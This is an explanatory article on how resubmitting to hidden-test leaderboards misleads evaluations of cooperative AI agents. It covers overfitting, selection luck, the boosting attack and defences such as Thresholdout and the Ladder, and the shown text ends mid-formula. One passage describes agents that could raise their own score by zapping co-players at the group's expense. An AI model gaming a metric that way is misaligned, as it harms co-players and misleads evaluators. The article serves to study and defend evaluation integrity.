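# How repeated leaderboard submissions distort evaluations of multi-agent cooperation

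## Hidden tests, unfamiliar co-players and resubmission

In a cooperation contest, teams submit AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, and the organisers measure how well those agents cooperate with others. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, call this quality cooperative intelligence, which is roughly the ability to reach one's own goals in ways that also serve the welfare of the group, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. Organisers keep some or all of the test situations secret so that teams cannot prepare for each one. They may also let a team revise and resubmit its agents after seeing their score. Each score reveals a little about the secret test, so after enough rounds a rising score may mean that the agents cooperate better, or only that they fit this one test and would do no better on another.

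### The river game

Cooperation is hardest in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly overlap and partly clash. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, places these games between games of pure common interest and games of pure conflict, where cooperation is impossible.

One small example is Cleanup, a video game that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built for *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Players earn one point for each apple they pick. Waste builds up in a shared river that feeds the orchard, slowing the apples' growth and stopping it past a certain level. Any player can clean the river, but it lies away from the orchard, so players can't pick apples while cleaning.

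As an invented example, suppose seven players share all apples equally, each player who cleans makes 14 more apples grow, and cleaning takes effort worth 5 apples. If all seven clean, each gets 14 − 5 = 9, but a player who stays in the orchard while the other six clean gets 12. If nobody cleans, everybody gets 0, but a player who cleans alone gets 2 − 5 = −3. Whatever the others do, a player gets 3 more by staying in the orchard than by cleaning. If every player reasons this way, nobody cleans and they all get 0 instead of 9.

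These numbers meet the formal definition of a social dilemma that Hughes and colleagues use. Mutual cooperation must beat both mutual defection (9 against 0) and being exploited (9 against −3). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be fear, greed or both. Here they have both, because a lone cleaner scores less than an idler among idlers (−3 against 0), and a player who drops out of a working group scores more than one who stays (12 against 9).

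The arithmetic simplifies the real game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time, so a third cleaner mostly wastes time. Whether a player should clean therefore depends on what the other six are doing, and no fixed amount of cleaning is right with every group of co-players.

### Why the test uses strangers

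Seven agents that learn the game together can settle into an arrangement particular to their group, such as two always cleaning and five always eating, and score very well together. If three of the eaters join a group of strangers, the river may fill up while each waits for somebody else to clean it. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without a test against unfamiliar players, researchers can mistake agents' adaptation to each other for progress.

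*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car maker that does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival models or will soon make up most of the traffic. The cars have to behave sensibly in both situations, with drivers they have never encountered.

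Most of the vocabulary comes from Melting Pot, the suite of test games that came out of this work. A *substrate* is the rules and setting of a game without its players, such as the map and the rate at which apples grow. *Focal agents* are the agents that a team submits and the contest scores. *Background agents* are the co-players that the organisers put in the game. A *scenario* is a substrate together with particular background agents and a set number of focal agents. In *resident mode* the focal agents are the majority, and in *visitor mode* they are the minority. Teams may train on the substrate as much as they like, but the background agents in the test are supposed to be new to their agents. A failure in the test should therefore reflect difficulty with unfamiliar co-players rather than with the substrate.

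Agapiou and colleagues list nine scenarios for the river game. Four of them show how much the right behaviour varies:

| Background agents | Mode | Focal / background | What pays for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists, who keep cleaning whatever the visitors do | Visitor | 3 / 4 | Eating, since the cleaning is already taken care of |
| Free riders, who eat and never clean | Resident | 4 / 3 | Cleaning all together, then getting back to the orchard before the free riders have eaten everything |
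| Turn-takers, who clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 steps | Visitor | 3 / 4 | Cleaning while the turn-takers eat |
| One reciprocator, who cleans when at least two others do | Resident | 6 / 1 | Cleaning enough to bring the reciprocator in |

The main score is the average reward per focal agent. The background agents' rewards do not enter into it, which matters further down.

### Submitting, reading the score, adjusting

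A *holdout* is test material that organisers keep from entrants and use only to score them. In a photo-labelling contest, the holdout is a set of photographs whose correct labels stay secret. In the river game, it is a set of scenarios. The *public leaderboard* is the ranking that entrants see during the contest, updated after each submission. The *final test* is the evaluation that decides the ranking after submissions close.

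Kaggle, the most widely used platform for prediction contests, calls its final test the private leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) explains how it works. Kaggle shuffles the test items and splits them into a public and a private part, without telling entrants which items are in which part. Entrants submit predictions for all the items, and the server scores both parts immediately but shows only the public score until the contest ends. Because one random shuffle normally produces both parts, they should be similar in kind and difficulty, which makes a gap between the two scores fairly easy to interpret. This may not be true of agent contests.

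In an agent contest, teams submit the agents themselves, and the organisers run them in the hidden scenarios. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, teams could submit twice a day, according to the schedule published by AIcrowd, the hosting platform. For ten days the leaderboard was to include an average score on scenarios that teams could not inspect, so each team could get up to twenty of these scores. Each team would then pick up to three of its submissions for the final test.

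In one turn of the cycle, again with invented scores, a team submits river agents that clean whenever the water looks dirty, and they score 0.70 on the leaderboard. The next day it submits the same agents, changed only to stay in the orchard for the first 200 steps, and they score 0.78. The team keeps the change and moves on to its next idea.

Nobody on the team has seen a hidden scenario, but the extra 0.08 suggests that waiting helps in at least some of them. One explanation may be that the holdout includes turn-takers that begin by cleaning. Melting Pot also has turn-takers that begin by eating, and the new rule works badly with those because nobody would clean the river for the first 200 steps. If the holdout contains mostly the first kind and the final test an even mixture, part of Tuesday's gain will disappear. But the leaderboard score could also have risen to 0.78 because waiting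 works well with most co-players, in which case the gain will last.

Blum and Hardt (2015) make the general statistical point in *The Ladder*. If a team fixes its entry without any knowledge of the holdout, the score is an unbiased estimate of how the entry would do on unlimited material of the same kind. It may be too high or too low in a given case, but it is right on average. Once earlier scores have shaped the entry, the entry depends on the material the organisers use to judge it, and the score is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. This can happen without cheating, as it did with the team on Tuesday, which only did what the format encourages.

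### Five reasons a score can mislead

*Adaptive overfitting*, the best-known problem with resubmission, is a score gain that comes from adjusting entries to earlier scores on the same holdout and disappears on fresh material of the same kind. In the river game, a team learns from twenty scores that its agents should wait 200 steps, but the rule works only because most of the hidden turn-takers happen to clean first. When a team overfits this way, its first submission should do about as well on fresh scenarios as on the holdout, and its later ones should fall increasingly short of their holdout scores. Roelofs and colleagues note that pervasive overfitting would appear as a plateau in a plot of public against final scores, with public scores still rising while final scores stall.

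Luck can produce a similar-looking result. If twenty teams submit equally good river agents, the team whose agents had the luckiest test runs takes first place with a score it is unlikely to repeat. This *selection effect* comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores. If the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the twenty scores will be about 0.09 above the entry's true level on average. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, stress that this bias remains even when the entries are fixed in advance, have had no exposure to the test material and are tested only once.

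A lucky winner and an overfitted winner both score lower on fresh scenarios, so a drop alone doesn't distinguish them. But the drop expected from luck depends on the noise in the scores, the number of competing entries and how close their scores are, so a statistician can estimate it without knowing anything about feedback. A drop that is clearly larger than this estimate and grows from early to late submissions suggests adaptation. Rerunning the winner in the same hidden scenarios with new random events also helps, but it removes only the luck of particular runs, not the luck of having drawn scenarios that suit the entry.

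Resubmission also directly increases the selection effect. A team that submits twenty trivially different versions of one agent and keeps the best gets twenty chances at a lucky score, even if it learns nothing from any of the results.

A third possibility is that the two tests differ. Suppose the public leaderboard uses rivers with one free rider and the final test uses rivers with three: every team's score falls, including the scores of teams that submitted once and never looked at the leaderboard. This is *distribution shift*, a difference in kind or difficulty between tests that changes scores without any overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a useful way to do the accounting. They work with error rates; in terms of scores, the drop from an old test to a new one splits into three parts:

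$$s - s' = (s - \mu) + (\mu - \mu') + (\mu' - s')$$

The agents score $s$ on the old test and $s'$ on the new one. Their average scores over endless scenarios of the old and new kinds would be $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The drop in score, $s - s'$, is the sum of three differences. Recht and colleagues call the first, $s - \mu$, the adaptivity gap and the second, $\mu - \mu'$, the distribution gap. The third, $\mu' - s'$, is due to chance in drawing the new test. If an entry was picked because it came top, $s - \mu$ also includes selection luck.

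Nobody can observe $\mu$ or $\mu'$, so we cannot tell from a single entry's drop which bracket accounts for it. Recht and colleagues compare many entries instead. If the heavily tuned later entries lose more than the early ones, adaptation is the likely cause. If early and late entries lose about the same, the new test is probably just harder. I think this comparison is less clean for cooperation, because three free riders may hurt one style of play far more than another. A shift can then reshuffle the ranking without any overfitting.

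*Leaked test material* is an older problem. For example, the code of a hidden reciprocator might appear in a public repository, and a team might train its agents against it for a month before entering. The sign of a leak is an advantage that is present at the first submission, before the team has seen any scores, and limited to the leaked scenarios. It should disappear on newly written scenarios of the same kind. Agents that are language models can be checked more directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper, counts a test item as leaked when a model reproduces it word for word. Organisers can also plant a unique random string in their test files and check whether a model can complete it.

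The last reason, unrelated to hidden material, is that the metric may reward the wrong behaviour. Players in the river game can zap one another with a beam that removes the target for 50 steps, so focal agents could raise their own average at everybody else's expense by zapping the turn-takers whenever they come to eat. Their score might hold up on every check described so far, including reruns, fresh scenarios and the final test, because the agents really are good at what the metric measures. To catch the problem, somebody has to measure something else or watch the games. Agapiou and colleagues suggest recording the background agents' average reward as a secondary measure, to see whether the focal agents leave them worse off.

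Interpreting that check also takes judgement. Focal agents that never clean among altruists appear to be free-riding, but Agapiou and colleagues point out that eating also maximises the group's total reward there, since the altruists clean anyway and rarely eat. If seven copies of the agent behaved the same way together, the orchard would have no fruit.

Several of these causes can affect the same score, and only some of them involve resubmission. For cooperation contests, the question is therefore which of the five causes the evidence shows, and how much resubmission contributes to any misleading score.

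## Theory: how scores reveal a hidden test

When a team fixes its entries in advance, their scores are unbiased and their likely error is limited, even across thousands of entries. Most of that protection disappears once the team sees its scores between submissions.

### Entries fixed in advance

Suppose a contest asks a yes/no question about each photograph in a holdout of $n$ photographs, drawn independently at random. A team fixes $k$ entries in advance. Entry $t$ has accuracy $s_t$ on the holdout and true accuracy $\mu_t$ over the population the photographs were drawn from. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, the chance that $s_t$ and $\mu_t$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$.

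The chance that at least one of the $k$ entries is off by that much cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Statisticians call this the union bound, and it gives

$$\Pr\big(|s_t-\mu_t|>\varepsilon \text{ for some } t\big)\;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

To find a margin of error that holds for all $k$ entries at once with 95% probability, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$:

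$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 4,000 photographs, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for one entry, 3.5 for 400 entries and 4.2 for 40,000. The last hundredfold increase adds less than a point because the margin grows with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, where $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, note that the number of fixed questions can grow almost exponentially with $n$ before the guarantee fails. The selection effect remains, since the best of 400 scores is probably a lucky one, but the formula puts a small upper bound on how much luck inflates it.

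### The step that fails

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an entry that would stay the same if the organisers redrew the holdout. In the example with 400 entries, each entry has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of a holdout score that is off by more than 3.5 points. But if a team picked its entry because of earlier scores, a different holdout would have produced different scores, and therefore a different entry. The earlier scores may have led the team to an entry that this particular holdout overrates, even if such entries are rare.

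The union bound can still be used if it covers every entry that the team might have submitted under any possible feedback, including those it never submitted. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if $b$ bits are enough to write down the feedback that shaped an entry, the entry has at most $2^b$ possible versions, and the chance of a misleading score grows by a factor of at most $2^b$.

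If a team reads 400 scores and notes only whether each one beats 50%, it gets 400 bits, so its next entry has up to $2^{400}$ possible versions. Replacing $k$ with $2^{400}$ raises the margin for 4,000 photographs from 3.5 points to 18.7. Because the logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$, the margin now grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

By the same reasoning, feedback does little harm when a team has few possible entries. If a team adjusts only one setting with 50 possible values, it has 50 possible entries, and the bound for 50 fixed entries holds however the team searches among them.

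### The boosting attack

The 18.7 points are an upper limit, and a team might not get anywhere near it. Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to get a good part of the way there, which they call the boosting attack:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers, flipping a coin for every photograph.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50% and throw the rest away.
3. For each photograph, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

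A team can score above chance without looking at a single photograph. Suppose again that $n$ is 4,000 and $k$ is 400. A list of answers chosen by coin flip gets half right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/4000}$, or 0.79 percentage points. The best of 400 such lists typically scores about three standard deviations above that average, at $50 + 2.97 \times 0.79 = 52.3\%$, and the gain comes entirely from selection.

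About 200 lists score above 50%. The upper half of a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept lists are right on about 50.63% of the holdout. For any one photograph, 200 votes at 50.63% give 101.26 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}/2 = 7.07$. The majority is right when more than 100 votes are correct. The average is $1.26/7.07 = 0.18$ standard deviations above 100, so the majority is right 57.1% of the time. Voting therefore turns an average edge of 0.63 points per list into an edge of about 7 points.

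On fresh photographs, the majority entry and the best single list are both right 50% of the time, because a majority of coin flips is just another coin flip. For other contest sizes, the same steps give a false gain of about $0.225\sqrt{k/n}$ as long as the gain is small. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a bias of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ in general. The table shows how differently the two kinds of error grow, for a holdout of 4,000 labels:

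| Random lists submitted | 95% margin if all entries are fixed | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.2 points | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | ±3.7 points | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used to compute the leaderboard score. The attacker did not need to know which ones. With more submissions, the leaderboard score kept improving while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because the attack still works when scores are off by up to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop it.

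The attack involves very little adaptation, because the random lists do not depend on one another's scores and only the final entry uses the feedback. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) makes this point about its own version of the attack, which also weights each list by how well it scored. By the arithmetic above, that weighting would lift the vote from 57% to about 62%.

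Contests with more than two possible answers are harder to exploit, because a vote among many options takes more evidence to settle on the right one. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of options. They tried their best attack on ImageNet, a photo-labelling test with 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels, using a real model's top guesses to narrow down the options. With 5,000 submissions they gained about 3 points, compared with 7 in the coin-flip example at the same ratio of submissions to items. They also doubt that a well-intentioned team would carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

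Other kinds of score can be attacked too. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a code notebook that simulates a Kaggle contest on predicting hospital stays, starts from two complete solutions rather than coin flips. The attacker creates random mixtures by taking each patient's prediction from one solution or the other. The attacker then keeps the mixtures that beat the average of the two solutions and combines them by a vote on each patient. The method gains little if the two solutions are too similar. This version is more relevant to agents because a team could mix two styles of play in the same way.

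### Limits on any scoring rule

Organisers could replace the plain average with a more sophisticated method, but there is a limit to what any replacement can do. Hardt and Ullman proved this first, followed soon afterwards by Steinke and Ullman (2014) in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*.

In the theoretical model, a scoring program holds $n$ random items from a population and answers questions about the whole population, such as what share of all photographs an entry would label correctly. Each question may depend on earlier answers, and every answer must be close to the truth. Hardt and Ullman showed that no efficient program can accurately answer slightly more than $n^3$ such questions. Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about $n^2$. Both results assume that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These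 functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The limit can't be lowered much further, because an efficient method that adds noise to its answers can already handle about $n^2$ questions.

The attacker in these proofs knows the population but not which items the program holds. It asks a batch of questions built from a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. The answers reveal one hidden item, which later questions leave out. After enough rounds, the program has almost no unexposed items left to base its answers on, and the attacker can easily find a question that the program gets badly wrong. Hardt and Ullman's proof uses about $n$ rounds of about $n^2$ questions each. Steinke and Ullman use codes that adjust as the answers come in, which reduces the total number of questions by a factor of $n$.

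Most contests are far from this limit. With 4,000 items, $n^2$ is 16 million, whereas the boosting attack distorts a plain average by 7 points after 400 submissions. The proofs also require a population far too varied for $n$ items to cover. If the river game had only a dozen possible scenarios and the holdout contained all of them in the right proportions, there would be nothing to overfit to. The limit applies only to programs that answer every question in full, so the Ladder and Thresholdout, two scoring rules that reveal less, are not bound by it.

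### Why episodes are not test items

All these formulas depend on $n$, the number of independent test items. In a photo contest, $n$ is the number of photographs. In an agent contest, $n$ is smaller than the number of episodes (single play-throughs of a scenario with new random events) when episodes share the same co-players. Organisers can run thousands of episodes, but 100 episodes with the same free riders mostly show how an agent does with those free riders.

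The mathematics is a standard cluster-sampling argument, the kind survey statisticians use when they interview several people in each household. Suppose the organisers draw $n$ scenarios independently and run $m$ episodes of each. An agent's score in episode $j$ of scenario $i$ is

$$y_{ij}=\mu_i+e_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the agent's long-run average in that scenario and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of the episode. The long-run averages vary between scenarios with variance $\tau^2$, and the luck has variance $\sigma^2$. The overall score is the average of $n$ independent values of $\mu_i$ plus the average of $nm$ independent values of $e_{ij}$. The variance of an average is the variance of one term divided by the number of terms, so

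$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}$$

More episodes shrink only the second part. As an invented example, suppose river agents' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.15 between scenarios, and single episodes of one scenario have a standard deviation of 0.30:

| Scenarios × episodes | Between-scenario part | Episode part | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
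| 9 × 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.112 |
| 9 × 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.059 |
| 9 × 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.051 |
| 90 × 10 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |

The last two rows use the same 900 episodes, but spreading them over ten times as many scenarios makes the score almost three times as precise. With nine scenarios, no number of episodes can bring the standard deviation below 0.05. An analyst who treated the 900 episodes in the third row as independent would report a standard deviation of 0.011, which is about four and a half times too small. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's *design effect*, $1+\rho(m-1)$, gives this error as a ratio of variances, where $\rho$ is the share of a single episode's variance that comes from the scenario and $m$ is the number of episodes per scenario. *GYROval (2026)*, a test of cultural values in language models, quotes it for the same purpose. Here $\rho$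 is 0.2 and $m$ is 100, so the true variance is 20.8 times the variance the analyst would report.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same split for language models that answer each question several times, and warns against pooling the answers as if they were independent. Questions that share a source cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, correcting for the shared passages raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) extend the argument to agents. They add that more attempts can make the score on the benchmark's own tasks as precise as desired, but don't reduce the uncertainty about other tasks.

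Differences between tasks can account for most of the total variance. *L2-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs of each, attributes 85 to 92% of the variance to them. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the noise from repeated answers is usually larger than the variance between questions when two models answer the same questions and the analyst looks only at the difference between them. The same questions are hard for similar models, so most of the difficulty cancels out. Extra runs then make the comparison considerably more precise. The cancellation is probably weaker for cooperation. The waiting rule suits only one kind of turn-taker, so even with two nearly identical agents, which one scores higher can change from scenario to scenario.

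Co-players need the same care as scenarios. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (2025)* reports 2,400 test episodes, but these involve only 24 unfamiliar partners, each playing 20 episodes in each of five layouts. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) had agents share the controls of a simulated lunar lander with 50 partners they had never trained with. For conclusions about new partners, the effective sample size is at most 24 in the first test and 50 in the second. It could be lower still, since partners trained by the same method tend to resemble each other.

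This dependence also makes the theory of feedback less applicable. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022) observe in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* that nearly all of that theory assumes independent items. They recover some of the guarantees when the dependence is limited, but *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) still describes the correlated case as far less well understood. For agent contests, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is therefore a rough guide, where $n$ counts distinct scenarios and co-players.

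Running more episodes per scenario makes the ranking fairer, because less depends on lucky runs, but it also gives every team more precise feedback to fit. All of a team's submissions face the same hidden scenarios, so only episode noise blurs the comparison between two versions. For example, one team's score rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after it added the waiting rule. If the holdout has nine scenarios with the noise assumed above, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14 with one episode per scenario, and the team could not tell the rise from chance. With 100 episodes per scenario, the standard deviation is 0.014, and the rise is too large to be chance. The team can then be confident that waiting suits these nine scenarios, but it has learned almost nothing about whether waiting suits others.

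### What an agent needs for the attack to work

In the photo contest, an entry is a list of answers, and the attacker can change each one independently. An agent, however, is a single program that plays every scenario. To repeat the attack, a team needs agents that behave differently in different hidden scenarios, so the agents have to recognise the scenario, or their co-players, while playing. They need a clue that appears early enough to act on and stays the same across episodes. If the same free riders look different in every episode, the agent will choose its behaviour more or less at random, and the team won't be able to learn anything useful about any one scenario from the score.

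The team itself does not need to see the scenarios. Feldman and colleagues note that an attacker can run their main attack without access to the test items, because a rule can choose the answer to each item when it comes up. For example, a river agent could watch its co-players for 50 steps, then decide whether to eat or clean first based on what they did.

Suppose these opening moves distinguish nine hidden scenarios. The team first submits an agent that always eats first, then nine versions that each switch to cleaning first after a different opening. If the scores contained no noise, these ten submissions would reveal whether eating or cleaning first is better in each scenario.

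A team learns much less from its scores when its agent plays the same way with everybody, because each change to the agent affects all the scenarios at once. Some trained agents end up like this. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents*, agents that could act faster were under less pressure to model their partner, and they settled on behaviour that did not depend on the partner's properties. This is a problem for cooperation contests, because the attack requires an agent that can read a co-player and respond to it, and that ability is a large part of what the contests are meant to reward.

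Unlike in the coin-flip example, what a team learns from its scores can also help on new tests. Random labels have no pattern, so learning them doesn't help an attacker classify new photographs. But if a team learns from its scores that its agents should eat first among altruists, the agents will still benefit when they meet new altruists. The gain disappears if the agents recognise the altruists by an incidental feature, such as the direction in which those particular bots turn on their third step. The leaderboard score rises by the same amount in both cases, so only a test with new co-players can distinguish them.

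## Theory: reusable holdouts, differential privacy and the Ladder

Teams overfit a holdout by learning from their scores, so organisers can protect it by limiting what each score reveals. Two methods from 2015, Thresholdout and the Ladder, do this. Thresholdout returns the training score unless it differs from the holdout score by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the holdout score with added noise. The Ladder shows a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but these require far more test items than an agent contest has.

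### Differential privacy

The noise in Thresholdout follows the theory of *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one data item can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two holdouts $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single item and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta$$

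Swapping one item for another changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about $1+\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The term $\delta$ allows a small additional change in probability. When $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called *pure* differential privacy.

An average score with added noise is the simplest example of differential privacy. In a holdout of $n = 4{,}000$ photographs, swapping one photograph moves an entry's average by at most $1/n$. Suppose the organisers add noise of scale $\sigma = 0.01$ from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially rare. Moving the average by $1/n$ changes the probability of any reported score by a factor of at most $e^{1/(\sigma n)}$, so $\varepsilon = 1/(0.01 \times 4000) = 0.025$.

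To see why this limits overfitting, take an entry that a team built from such noisy scores, and pick one photograph in the holdout. Imagine that the organisers had swapped it for another before the contest began. The team's entry would then owe nothing to the original photograph, and its chance of labelling it correctly would be its true accuracy. But the real and imagined holdouts differ in only one item, so the chance in the real contest is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high, plus $\delta$. The same argument works for every photograph, so the entry's holdout score $s$ and true accuracy $\mu$ satisfy

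$$\mathbb{E}[s]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\mu]+\delta$$

If all the feedback in a contest has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.025 and a $\delta$ of zero, an entry made of coin flips can average at most 51.3% on the holdout, whereas the boosting attack reached 57.1%. Dwork and colleagues also show that in a single contest, if $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $\tau$, the chance that a score exceeds the truth by $\tau$ or more is at most $3e^{-\tau^2 n}$.

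This argument is about the team's entry, while the organisers add noise only to their replies. It still applies because differential privacy holds under later processing. A team can plot the noisy scores, train new models on them or take a vote among old ones, but without other access to the holdout it can't make its entry depend on any one photograph more than the replies already did.

Differential privacy also *composes* over adaptive rounds. Even if a team bases each submission on earlier replies, adding up the $\varepsilon$ values of the separate replies gives a valid $\varepsilon$ for the whole sequence, and the same holds for $\delta$. Organisers can therefore set a privacy budget for a contest without predicting what teams will do. For $k$ replies with the same small $\varepsilon$, a sharper rule gives a total of roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}$ but adds a failure probability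 of $\delta'$.

The budget runs out quickly if every reply uses some of it. With 400 replies at 0.025 each, the total is 10 by simple addition and about 2.9 by the sharper rule (with $\delta'$ at one in a million). Since $e^{2.9}$ is about 18, even the sharper rule gives no useful guarantee. For scores between 0 and 1, bringing the total down to 0.05 would require noise with a scale of 2 by simple addition, or about 0.5 by the sharper rule.

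### Thresholdout

Thresholdout saves most of this budget by using a second source of information. A team normally has a training set, on which it can compute its own average score. If that average is close to the holdout average, the organisers can confirm it and reveal almost nothing. Dwork and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The organisers choose a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The program adds Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$.
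2. When an entry arrives, the program checks the budget. If $B$ has run out, it refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise, it computes the entry's average score on the training set and on the holdout, and adds fresh Laplace noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the noisy threshold.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than this threshold, the program returns the training average. The budget stays as it is.
5. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale $\sigma$, takes 1 off $B$, and draws new noise for $T$.

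With a threshold of 0.04, for example, an entry that scores 0.74 in training and 0.73 on the holdout gets the reply 0.74. The team already knew that number, so it learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If a later entry scores 0.80 in training and 0.70 on the holdout, the reply might be 0.71, and the team uses one unit of its budget. Without noise on the threshold, a team could submit slightly different entries until the reply switched, and work out the holdout average from the switching point.

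Confirmations add almost nothing to the privacy loss under a standard tool called the sparse vector technique. The whole interaction is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2B/(\sigma n)$, which does not include the number of submissions.

The theorem promises that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every reply is within $\tau$ of the truth as long as fewer than $B$ entries have had training averages that were wrong by more than $\tau/2$. $B$ is therefore the number of times a team may fool itself on its training data before the service ends. For $k$ submissions, the required holdout size is of order

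$$n\;\approx\;\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(k/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}$$

The fraction is about what the organisers would need for $k$ entries fixed in advance, and the second factor increases that amount to allow for entries that depend on earlier results. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with $n$, provided that $B$ grows more slowly than $n^2$.

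The constants are much less encouraging. For small $B$, the settings in the proof require $n \ge 1536\,B\,\ln(4k/\beta)/\tau^2$. With 400 submissions, a budget of $B = 10$ and an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, the holdout needs about 16 million items, whereas 484 would be enough for 400 entries fixed in advance.

Dwork and colleagues did not intend anyone to use those settings directly, and their experiment shows that much weaker ones can work. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. From these, the analyst chose the $k$ attributes with the strongest training correlations and built a classifier that let them vote on each label. With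 $k = 500$, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but 50% on fresh data. The holdout was no longer a valid check because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

When the same analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training average whenever it differs from the holdout average by less than the threshold. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and an ideal classifier could reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the noise had not hidden the real pattern. Each result averages 100 repetitions, but all of them involve one fairly simple analyst, and the experiments used Gaussian noise instead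 of the Laplace noise in the proof.

### SparseValidate

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, a method that needs no noise. A team may ask any yes/no question about the holdout, such as "Does this entry's holdout score fall more than 5 points below its training score?" The organisers limit both the total number of questions and the number of yes answers, and they stop answering once either limit is reached.

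The proof relies on counting the possible histories of yes-or-no answers. If at most five of 400 answers can be yes, the positions of those yes answers fully describe a history, so there are only about $2^{36}$ histories instead of $2^{400}$. For a holdout of 4,000 photographs, this reduces the margin of error for the team's next entry from 18.7 points to 6.0. SparseValidate reports only that an entry has failed a check, so the team doesn't learn its correct score.

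### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt developed the counting idea into a scoring rule for public leaderboards. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for each team's best entry, and can leave the rest unscored. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls this the leaderboard principle. If the entries submitted so far have true scores $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_t$ and the leaderboard shows $R_t$, the *leaderboard error* is

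$$\max_{1\le t\le k}\Big|\max_{1\le i\le t}\mu_i-R_t\Big|$$

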